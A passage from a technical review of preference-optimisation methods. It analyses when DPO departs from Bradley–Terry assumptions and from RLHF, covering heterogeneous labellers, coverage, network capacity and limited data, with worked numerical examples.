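| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO with Pal and colleagues' penalty | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO's advantage is largest when the training data differ from the test data. DPO trained on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy in some subjects. In biology, it reduced accuracy from 55.9% to 52.4%, whereas AuxDPO raised it to 75.1%. In one test of a smaller Llama model, IPO gained more than AuxDPO on a different measure, whether the model scores the correct answer above an incorrect one.

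It is less clear that AuxDPO does better for the reason given in its theory. In practice, it has offsets only for the responses in the dataset, which according to the paper are usually far fewer than the network's parameters. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, the condition holds exactly only when every offset is zero, which makes AuxDPO the same as DPO. For large models, the implementation therefore enforces the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and keeps the offsets away from zero. The offsets may then act more like a separate trainable margin for each pair, and Hong and colleagues found that even a constant margin improves DPO.

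Experiments with fewer trainable parameters fit the theory better. AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter, and the network's limits should matter most in those cases.

### What survives without Bradley–Terry

The projection formula depends on the labellers only through p, so it also describes what DPO does when people don't follow Bradley–Terry. It doesn't directly say what the resulting policy looks like. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer an explicit answer that they derive without assuming Bradley–Terry:

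π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

Here π_w and π_l are the distributions of winning and losing responses. The derivation assumes that the winner and loser of each pair are independent. Pukdee and colleagues show that this independence makes the preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly, so the formula doesn't cover labellers whose preferences violate Bradley–Terry.

The formula can also fail when labellers follow the model, because choosing between two given responses makes the winner and loser dependent. In the running example, with all three pairs equally common, C accounts for 49% of winners and 18% of losers. At β = 1, the formula gives the policy (0.176, 0.291, 0.533) instead of the correct (0.263, 0.316, 0.421).

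A weaker statement holds much more generally. Suppose that both responses in a pair come independently from a distribution μ and that the policy can be any distribution. As explained earlier, each response's predicted win rate at the minimum equals its actual win rate against opponents from μ. The predicted rate rises with the response's implicit reward, so the implicit rewards rank the responses by how often they actually win. In voting theory, this average win rate is the Borda count:

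Borda(y) = average over y′ drawn from μ of P(y ≻ y′|x)

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to interpret reward learning as a voting rule. The Borda rule favours responses that do fairly well against most alternatives over those that some people love and others dislike. If a developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, as many do, the ranking instead follows the number of majority contests each response wins, which is known as the Copeland rule.

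When the network is limited, the learned reward may not even rank responses by Borda count. If every labeller ranks the responses consistently and all of them prefer one response to another, the preferred response must have the higher Borda count. But Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that a reward that is linear in fixed features can reverse a unanimous preference, even when every labeller has compared every pair. This can happen because the same weights determine all the reward gaps, so a better fit to the other comparisons can outweigh a worse fit to the unanimous one.

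### The wrong link function

In the mildest violation of Bradley–Terry, labellers share a reward r but choose y over y′ with probability Φ(r(y) − r(y′)), where the link function Φ is increasing but not logistic. A response with a higher reward still wins more often, so DPO with an unrestricted policy still ranks the responses correctly, but it estimates the reward gaps incorrectly.

Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and preferences follow a probit model, whose link is the cumulative normal distribution. Then B beats A and C beats B 84.1% of the time, and C beats A 97.7% of the time. DPO converts 84.1% into a reward gap of 1.67 and 97.7% into a gap of 3.76, which is more than the 3.34 obtained by adding the two smaller gaps. At β = 1, training therefore multiplies the reference policy's probability ratio of C to A by 28 if labellers compare only A with B and B with C, and by 43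 if they compare only A with C.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids choosing a link function. It replaces the penalty with a limit κ on the policy's average divergence from the reference, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward within that limit. Doubling all the rewards no longer changes the best policy, so the method doesn't need the rewards' scale, which can't be identified when the link is unknown. It only needs to learn the relative sizes of the reward gaps.

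In the running example, C beats B as often as B beats A, so the two reward gaps are equal under any strictly increasing link. The policy must therefore be proportional to π_ref multiplied by (1, k, k²). If the limit on the KL divergence is 0.161, k must be 2, and the policy is again (0.263, 0.316, 0.421). The developer still has to choose how far the policy may move from π_ref, but no longer needs to know how reward gaps translate into choice probabilities.

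Comparing three responses does not always determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps between them. If C beat B 70% of the time and B beat A 60% of the time, the gap from B to C would be larger than the gap from A to B, but it could be twice as large or ten times as large, depending on the link function that converts gaps into preference probabilities. Kallus proves that sufficiently varied comparisons remove this ambiguity. Suppose each gap t were replaced with m(t), where m is an increasing function. The gap from A to C must still be the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), where u and v are the original sizes of those two gaps. If the data contain enough combinations of u and v, m can only multiply every gap by the same number.

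Those combinations can come from many prompts, provided that the same link applies to all of them. Kallus also assumes that the network can represent the best policy, so the method handles a wrong choice model but not a network too limited to represent that policy. For each candidate policy, one version finds the non-decreasing link that best fits the choices, then picks the policy with the best fit overall. The experiments, on synthetic data and with Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, are proofs of concept.

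### Noise that differs between responses

People may judge a plain factual answer consistently but disagree widely about a joke. No single link then fits every pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which each response has its own noise. The value a labeller assigns to y is normally distributed with mean r(y) and standard deviation s(y), where s now denotes noise instead of the implicit reward. The preference probability is

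P(y ≻ y′) = Φ((r(y) − r(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution

Suppose A, B and C have means of 0, 1 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, 1 and 8. B beats A 76% of the time, while C beats A 60% of the time and B 55%. C has the highest mean and wins most of its comparisons with each of the others. But if all three pairs are equally common, B wins 61% of its comparisons and C only 57%, so DPO gives B the highest implicit reward and gets even the ranking wrong.

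Comparisons don't identify the noise, so modelling it explicitly doesn't solve the problem. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, or adding the same constant to every mean, leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. Bradley–Terry avoids the scaling problem only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance. With just three responses the ambiguity is greater, since three preference probabilities can't determine three means and three standard deviations.

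Their solution is to ask an additional question about each response on its own: does its value exceed a low threshold τ₁, and does it exceed a higher threshold τ₂? Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the cumulative normal distribution equals the two proportions of "yes" answers. Then

s(y) = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r(y) = τ₁ + s(y) z₁

For C, with thresholds of 0 and 4, 60% of the judgements exceed the lower threshold and 40% exceed the higher one. This gives z₁ = 0.25 and z₂ = −0.25, so the standard deviation is 4/0.5 = 8 and the mean is 0 + 8 × 0.25 = 2. The thresholds also set the zero point and the unit, which comparisons do not. The proof uses only the threshold judgements, so they could identify the mean and standard deviation without any comparisons.

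Few preference datasets include such judgements, so Fang and colleagues generated them with an existing reward model or with a DeepSeek model as judge. They then trained explicit reward models on four datasets with several labels per pair. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the MultiPref dataset, its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, was 71.7% with Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with the noise model without thresholds, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with thresholds. On a second test, PPE-P, two of the versions with thresholds did worse than Bradley–Terry, scoring 56.3% and 58.2% compared with 59.3%.

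The threshold labels also pass on the opinions of a stronger judge, which could improve a reward model however it represents noise, so the gain on RewardBench may not come from identifying the noise. If a single judge scores each response once, the fitted noise partly measures how hard that judge's score is to predict, rather than how much people disagree.

### The choice of comparisons can change the ranking

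In the noisy example, whether B or C ranks first depends on how often A is sampled, because B's main advantage over C is that it beats A more reliably. B has the higher average win rate if A makes up more than about 23% of the sampled responses, and C does if A makes up less. Even unlimited data wouldn't remove this dependence on sampling. If the preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model, the best policy would be the same for every sampling distribution that covers all the responses.

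For any number of responses greater than two, Chen, He and colleagues construct preferences with a clear order from best to worst for which training can rank the best response anywhere from first to second-last, depending on the sampling distribution. They prove this for IPO, but it also holds for DPO whenever DPO has a best policy, because both methods order implicit rewards by average win rate. They also show that if one response beats each of the others more than half the time, training ranks it first under some sampling distribution. In the example, this means sampling A less often.

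Near-duplicates can change the ranking in the same way. If a developer samples evenly from A, B and C, A's share is 33% and B ranks first. If the list contains two wordings each of B and C, A's share falls to 20% and C ranks first, although nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. The correction requires a measure of how similar two responses are, so the developer must decide which differences matter.

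The labellers' combined preferences may also have no order to recover. Suppose one labeller ranks the responses C, B, A, a second ranks them B, A, C, and a third ranks them A, C, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two out of three prefer B to A, two out of three prefer C to B, and two out of three prefer A to C. This is the cycle from the first section, and sampling the responses equally gives all three the same reward. If half the sampled responses are A and a quarter each are B and C, the average win rates are 50% for A, 54% for B and 46% for C. B now ranks first only because A, the response it beats, is sampled most often.

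Training in rounds can then make the policy oscillate, because each update changes the responses compared in the next round. A policy that favours B produces more responses like B, which raises the win rate of C. Once the policy shifts towards C, the win rate of A rises in the same way. Chen, He and colleagues prove that such oscillations can continue indefinitely when most new samples come from the current policy and each update is large. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

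Nash learning from human feedback, another method that Halpern and colleagues survey, looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. It does not try to find a reward. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the method gives each response in the cycle a probability of one third, and in the noisy example it always chooses C.

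### Pooling labellers who disagree

The cycle came from pooling people with different tastes, as ordinary preference datasets do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person's preferences follow Bradley–Terry with their own rewards, and takes the average reward as the goal. It proves that the pooled preferences of such people generally don't follow Bradley–Terry. In one of its examples, three equally common types of people judge summaries of different lengths.

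| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Implicit reward from DPO, up to a constant | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first. Type 1 prefers the long summary to the medium one by 3 points, and the other two types prefer the medium one by 1 point each. The logistic function turns these gaps into probabilities of 5%, 73% and 73% of choosing the medium summary, which average 50.3%. Type 1's probability is 45 percentage points below 50%, and the other two are each 23 above it, so the two weak preferences together slightly outweigh the strong one.

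With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty is (0.368, 0.264, 0.368). DPO's policy is (0.332, 0.336, 0.332), almost the same as the reference.

Bradley–Terry fits the pooled choices in this example perfectly, so a developer would see no sign of a problem. The same data could have come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent, with rewards of 0, 0.013 and 0, and the medium summary has the highest average reward. No algorithm can rank the summaries correctly in both cases, since the data are identical. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons don't identify the ranking by average reward under any continuous model of choice. Halpern and colleagues note an exception for linear link functions, where the average win rate determines the average reward gap.

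Training can select a response with a much lower average reward than the best one. Halpern and colleagues cite a result by Gölz and others, which assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a person's odds of choosing one response over another are e^(η × reward gap). When η is large, the best response can have about η times the average reward, or possibly more, of the one that Bradley–Terry reward learning selects without a KL penalty. Any method that receives one comparison per person can fall short by a factor of about η/2, and Nash learning does no worse than that.

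Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for political groups from Pew Research Center surveys and simulated how the groups would choose between answers. For 306 of 1,519 questions, changing how often each answer came up could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. Although these are survey answers rather than language model responses, they suggest that the problem can arise without contrived preferences.

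Whether the average reward is the right goal is a separate question. Under Bradley–Terry, each person's rewards are measured in units of the noise in their own choices, so someone who chooses very consistently has larger reward gaps and more influence on the average. That consistency may reflect strong feelings or careful reading. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine people's rewards is a social and political choice as well as a technical one.

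### What labeller identities add

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps even if we know nothing else about them. Suppose each labeller in the example compares the medium and long summaries twice, choosing independently each time. In the divided population, 36% choose the medium summary both times, compared with 25% in the nearly indifferent population. This difference shows how much people's reward gaps vary.

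Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO's predicted preference probability. If h is the gap between the two implicit rewards and V is the variance of people's reward gaps for that pair, the corrected prediction is

σ(h) + (α/2) σ″(h) V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO, and the theory recommends α = 1. In a simulation with three types of people, DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version with α = 1 favoured the responses with the highest average reward. A larger α brought the policy closer still to the best one. The correction is only an approximation, which becomes poor when people differ greatly.

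An exact method needs every type to label every pair, and uses only the pairs on which all types agree. In the example, all three types choose the long summary over the medium one 6.9% of the time, and the medium one over the long one 2.5% of the time. The ratio is e, so the three reward gaps sum to 1 and average 1/3, which is the correct value. But the method discards the other 91% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this general form that leads to the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

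The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic-HH, with simulated labellers who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The policy's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs after ordinary DPO and on 71.7% after training on unanimous labels. The researchers obtained those labels by repeatedly sampling the three types' choices until all three agreed. The comparison therefore leaves out the method's main drawback, which is that real labellers would have to judge many more pairs to produce as many unanimous ones.

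Shirali and colleagues suggest a less wasteful alternative, which is to train a separate reward model for each type of labeller, average the scores, and use the average to relabel the pairs for DPO. This uses the disagreements, but the developer must know each labeller's type and train and store several reward models.

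## Is it the policy that reinforcement learning would have found?

Averaging several reward models, as Shirali and colleagues suggest, brings back the separate reward modelling that DPO was designed to remove. DPO and RLHF are provably equivalent under certain conditions, but real training rarely meets all of them. Many later papers call the two methods equivalent because DPO's loss is derived from the objective that RLHF maximises.

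### The equivalence and its conditions

Suppose that:

1. Labellers follow Bradley–Terry with finite rewards r.
2. Both methods train on the true preference probabilities, and the comparison graph for every prompt is connected.
3. Both methods use the same positive β and the same reference policy, which gives every response some probability.
4. The reward model can represent r, up to a shift for each prompt, and the policy can represent π*, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β).
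5. Every stage of training reaches its optimum.

Then RLHF and DPO both return π*. This follows from results in earlier sections. In a connected graph, the compared pairs determine every reward gap, so RLHF's reward model equals r up to a shift for each prompt. These shifts don't change the best policy, so RLHF returns π*. DPO also returns π* because it is the only policy whose implicit rewards have those gaps.

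| If this condition fails | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Both methods fit the wrong rewards, though they may fit the same wrong rewards |
| Connected graph | Many rewards and many policies fit equally well, and the two methods may settle on different ones |
| True probabilities | Both methods inherit the sampling error, and with hard labels neither the reward loss nor the DPO loss has a minimum |
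| Same β and reference | Each method can succeed at its own objective and return a different policy |
| Positive reference | RLHF never produces a response with zero reference probability, but DPO can |
| Representable r and π* | Either method can do better, depending on which of the two is out of reach |
| Exact optimisation | The result depends on the training algorithm and the stopping point |

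The two methods can also agree without finding π*. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) considers a reward model and a policy with matching classes, meaning that every reward the reward model can express is the implicit reward of some policy the network can express, and vice versa. Fitting the reward and fitting the policy are then the same optimisation problem. The reinforcement-learning stage doesn't change the result, because a policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward. This argument requires a best fit to exist, but it doesn't require Bradley–Terry, unlimited data or a connected graph. If there are several best fits, it shows only that the two methods have the same set of solutions.

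### Must the best policy prefer the winner?

Write δ for log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)), where y_w is the response that labellers choose more often. For π* the formula gives

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β,

where Δr is the reward gap. If the reference favours y_l strongly enough, δ* is negative and even the best policy finds the worse response more likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation tacitly excludes this case. According to their Theorem 3.5, the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if δ_ref > −Δr/β for every pair in the data.

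One pair is enough to test the claim. Let Δr = 1, β = 1 and δ_ref = −3, so the reference makes the worse response 20 times as likely as the better one. The condition fails, since −3 is below −1. RLHF's best policy has δ = −2, which leaves the worse response 7.4 times as likely. Labellers choose the better response 73% of the time, so the population loss of DPO is

−0.73 log σ(δ + 3) − 0.27 log σ(−δ − 3).

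| δ | Population loss | Loss on one hard label for y_w |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (reference) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 (RLHF's best policy) | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0 (both responses equally likely) | 0.855 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 1.616 | 0.002 |

The population loss is lowest at δ = −2, which is also where RLHF ends up. If a policy had reached δ = 0, DPO would move it back towards −2. Similarly, in the running example at β = 2, the best policy still makes A more likely than C, although labellers prefer C, and DPO finds that policy too.

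With one hard label, the loss keeps falling and δ grows without limit, so DPO does move away from δ = −2, but this happens whatever the sign of δ*. If δ_ref were +3, the condition would hold and δ* would be 4, yet the same hard label would still push δ past 4 without limit. Yang and colleagues use different losses for the two halves of their proof. To show that the condition is sufficient, they use the true preference probabilities. To show that it is necessary, they count only the triples in which the better response won, and that step works for any value of δ_ref. They also compare DPO on recorded labels with RLHF on the true reward, although a reward model trained on the same hard label would have no finite best fit either.

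In an appendix, Yang and colleagues grant that the algebraic substitution holds regardless of the sign of δ*, and say that only the equivalence of objectives needs their assumption. But with the true preference probabilities, the equivalence doesn't need it either. A narrower version of their warning is still fair. The DPO loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and the loss curve doesn't show this. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point about premature satisfaction. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's best policy can also give the rejected response a higher probability. A developer who wants the preferred response to be more likely needs a better reference, a smaller β or a different objective.

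For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they report that 45.5% of preference pairs violate the condition. The standard deviation of δ_ref was 46.69, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20. For long responses, δ_ref probably depends mostly on length and wording, and its sign is close to random. The reward scale looks odd, because the average reward gap is then only 0.02, at which Bradley–Terry labellers would pick the better response just 50.5% of the time. But even with a more plausible gap of 1, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition if δ_ref is roughly normally distributed. The 45.5% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often RLHF's best policy would favour the rejected response, but it doesn't measure how often DPO and RLHF disagree.

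### Constrained preference optimisation

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is constrained preference optimisation (CPO, which is not the reference-free CPO in the earlier benchmark table). They add γ times the average δ to RLHF's objective and, after an approximation, obtain the loss

−log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)))

The subtracted margin pushes δ upwards. In the test pair, a margin above 2 would make the best δ positive. By design, CPO therefore replaces RLHF's policy with one that favours the winner, rather than restoring agreement with RLHF.

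The formula is hard to apply literally to long text. If a response has a log-probability of −200, then 1/π_ref is about 10^87, and the margin is far larger than everything else inside σ. Every pair would then have a gradient weight of 1. This is the unweighted update that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. The margin is usable only if π_ref is something much larger than the probability of a whole response, such as an average probability per token.

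To test the effect of a bad reference model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from part of a dataset. They then ran DPO and CPO, starting from that model, on the rest of the data with its labels unchanged. The last two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Share of data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
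|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

CPO did clearly better than DPO with every corrupted reference. But no model in the experiment went through RLHF, so the results can't show that DPO had departed from the policy RLHF would have found. There is also no DPO score for an intact reference under the same judge, so we can't tell how much corruption hurt DPO. CPO scored 33.97% with the intact reference, and corruption lowered that by between 6 and 10 points, which is hard to reconcile with describing CPO as robust.

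When the researchers changed the DPO loss only by replacing every negative δ_ref with zero, the model scored 23.86% from an intact reference, ten points below CPO. Most of CPO's lead over that version must therefore come from something other than removing negative targets. A larger margin may be enough, as it was in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

### Responses outside the data

The condition on the comparison graph is a more serious obstacle to equivalence. In Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) state that every policy RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot find some of the policies that minimise this loss.

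Every policy that RLHF can produce also minimises the DPO loss. This follows from the substitution, because the optimal policy for a best-fitting reward has implicit rewards with the same gaps between responses as that reward. Xu and colleagues show that the converse is false with an example of three responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only preference record is that the first response beat the second. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) has zero DPO loss, but RLHF can't produce it because RLHF gives no probability to a response that has none under the reference policy.

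The example depends on the third response having a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer never produces. Suppose the probability were one in a million instead. At β = 1, a reward model that scored the third response 15.3 above the first would lead RLHF to the same 9-to-1 ratio between them. At β = 0.1, a lead of 1.5 would be enough. If every reference probability is positive and the reward model can output any number, the two sets of solutions are the same.

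In practice, the difference depends on how extreme a reward model's scores are. If the reference model gives a string of gibberish a log-probability 200 below the winner's, then at β = 0.1 the string needs a reward 20 higher than the winner's to become as likely, and few reward models would give it that. The DPO loss does not penalise any amount of probability on the string.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with eight prompts, eight responses and small networks. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas PPO's KL penalty kept such responses unlikely. They also report that PPO beat DPO in all their language-model tests, from dialogue to programming contests, but those tests don't isolate the effect of missing responses. They found that gradually updating the reference model during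 training was important for PPO, so PPO was no longer maximising the objective from which DPO is derived.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, express the difference as a requirement on the data. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference, and define two kinds of coverage:

- **Global coverage** means that no policy whatever gives a response more than C times its reference probability. This amounts to saying that the reference gives every response a probability of at least 1/C.
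- **Local coverage** imposes such a limit only on policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

DPO provably needs global coverage for a guarantee, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. This is because RLHF estimates its KL penalty on samples from the policy. If the policy drifts towards strange text, that text appears in the samples and raises the penalty. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset, so the same drift leaves its loss unchanged.

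Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference. Song and colleagues bound the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective by a multiple of C√ε, using the global C for DPO and the local C for RLHF. In the running example, the global C is 5 because the rarest response has probability 0.2. The global C is always at least the number of possible responses, which is so large for real text that the guarantee for DPO is not useful.

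The guarantee for RLHF assumes that the learned rewards stay between −R′ and R′. The best policy then earns at most 2R′ more than the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference can't exceed 2R′/β. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded reward model would let RLHF fail in the same way as DPO, but they consider this unrealistic because developers usually clip or normalise rewards.

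Bounded scores help in the running example, but only if β is not too small. Suppose labellers compare only A and B, and the reward model's scores must lie between 0 and 1.5. At β = 1, RLHF can give C any probability from 7.5% to 45%, depending on its score, while DPO's minimisers range from 0 to 100%. At β = 0.1, the same bounds allow RLHF to give C any probability from almost 0% to 99.95%. With β this small, the bounds keep a response's probability low only if the reference model makes that response extremely unlikely.

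Song and colleagues also explain why the usual equivalence argument is too strong. It assumes that the implicit reward is correct for every response, but supervised learning makes it accurate only on average, over responses like those in the training data.

Their own method, HyPO, adds the missing penalty to DPO. During training the policy writes some responses, and the loss includes λ times the KL divergence estimated from them. The new responses need no labels. On summaries of forum posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

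| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

HyPO improved on DPO at both sizes but remained behind published results for PPO. The running example suggests one reason why a penalty alone can't close the gap. When labellers compare only A and B, HyPO with a very small λ gives the policy (0.359, 0.431, 0.210). C's implicit reward is then the average of A's and B's, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This keeps C close to its reference probability, but the samples carry no information about whether C is good, whereas a reward model gives C a score, even if that score is a guess.

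Global coverage is also needed only in the worst case. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, point out that the original argument for DPO relies on coverage assumptions that nobody had stated formally. They study methods like DPO as ordinary loss minimisation, and require only that an accurate fit on the data imply an accurate fit on the target policy's responses. If rewards are linear in a set of features, the data need to cover the relevant features, not every response.

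Under this condition they bound the KL divergence of the learned policy from the target. They also assume that the network can represent the target and that all log-probabilities lie within fixed limits, which excludes the zero probability in the counterexamples. For long responses these limits must be very wide, which allows large margins. The logistic loss is nearly flat at large margins, and the bound gets weaker as the loss gets flatter. In a small test on summarisation, IPO's squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss, as this analysis predicts, and dropping the reference made the policy slightly but consistently worse.

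### When the networks are too limited

Even with perfect coverage, the reward model or the policy may not be able to represent what the theorem requires. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse these cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score each policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

| Can the reward model represent r? | Can the policy represent π*? | Result |
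|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No, and the classes match | Both methods do equally well |
| No | No, and the classes differ | Either can win |

In the previous section's one-parameter example, the reward model was adequate but the policy was limited. RLHF would pick the best available θ regardless of which pairs labellers compared, whereas DPO's choice of θ depended on the pairs. Sampling new pairs from the current policy, as online DPO does, doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues construct an example where online DPO remains worse than RLHF even with PILAF sampling.

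In the opposite case, the policy is unrestricted but the reward model must give B and C the same score in the running example. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward model scores both B and C 1.01 above A. RLHF at β = 1 then returns (0.267, 0.440, 0.293), which makes B the most likely response although C is better. This policy has an objective value of 0.60, compared with 0.64 for π*, which DPO finds.

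If the policy and reward networks are both too limited but their classes match, DPO and RLHF make the same error, and online DPO can beat both by comparing more relevant responses. If the classes differ, knowing that one contains the other isn't enough to predict which method will do better.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. It also did worse when both were limited, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. In the runs where the reward model was not limited, RLHF used the true reward, which developers don't have in practice.

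### When the data are limited

With finite data, there is a second difference, even between networks of equal size. An explicit reward model has to learn only the reward of a finished response, while a policy has to learn how each token changes the reward the whole response is likely to get, which depends on how the reference would continue the text. In the earlier token example, the correct log-ratio for k is 0.388. If the reference continued from k with b 40% of the time and c 60%, instead of b 60% and c 40%, the correct log-ratio would be 0.421, even with the same rewards.

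Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which a separately trained reward model can have a much smaller error than DPO. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, so a reward model trained with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights has an error of at most order √(k log d/n) for n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because the policy's target combines the reward with the reference policy and depends on all d features.

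With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, d/n is 1 and the other expression is 0.10. But d/n shrinks faster as data accumulate. Beyond about 1.1 million comparisons it is the smaller of the two, and the theorem no longer shows a difference between the methods. The theorem therefore gives reward modelling an advantage only at small sample sizes. In an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, the explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, which is consistent with the theory.

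The comparison also depends on β in an earlier analysis, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). It assumes rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. RLHF's statistical error is then of order √(d_R/n), and DPO's is of order d_P/(βn). With 100 features in each and 10,000 comparisons, both are 0.1 at β = 0.1, but DPO's rises to 1 at β = 0.01. If the true reward isn't linear, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's additional error is proportional to β, so a developer can reduce it by lowering β, but DPO then needs more data to keep its statistical error from rising.

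### Why reinforcement learning can help when the classes match

Swamy and colleagues tried to set up an experiment in which the two methods should agree. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and using the same human comparisons for both. The reward model differed from the policy only by one extra linear layer. The online method also used the DPO loss. For each post, the policy wrote 25 summaries, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair.

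Online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels. This is puzzling, because the reward model contains no information that wasn't in the original comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds none about people's preferences.

The experiments count against several explanations:

- **More training steps.** Both methods took the same number of steps when they started from the same model.
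- **A better penalty.** Both used the same form of regularisation. Better coverage of the policy's responses may contribute, but adding a KL penalty on sampled responses hadn't closed the gap in the HyPO experiments.
- **An easier optimisation problem.** If extra samples made the optimum easier to find, more of them should have helped. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage hardly changed the win rate.
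- **More varied data for the reward model.** Online training still improved the DPO policy when every compared summary came from a single model.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network trained on limited data tends to find a simple function that fits, and a simple reward may be close to the true one. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies, including many whose implicit rewards are complicated. As evidence that judging is simpler, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one was no better.

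On this account, the equivalence theorem is correct, but its premise that the two networks match fails in practice. Networks of the same size don't match in the relevant sense if one learns the right function from less data.

If the hypothesis is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, online training added at most about one percentage point to the DPO policy's win rate. It also added nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Judging by that score requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows it can write it out.

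Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so the comparisons cover much more of what the policy might write, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the human summaries for new posts, so online training shouldn't help under any theory in which it relies on an accurate reward model. A test on long summaries with a reward that is hard to learn but easy to satisfy would be more informative.

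The hypothesis also implies that the gap will close once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly. In the experiments, the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers increased the data from a small fraction of the dataset to all of it. Swamy and colleagues conclude that summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains. This is plausible, but it means that nobody has yet observed the gap closing.

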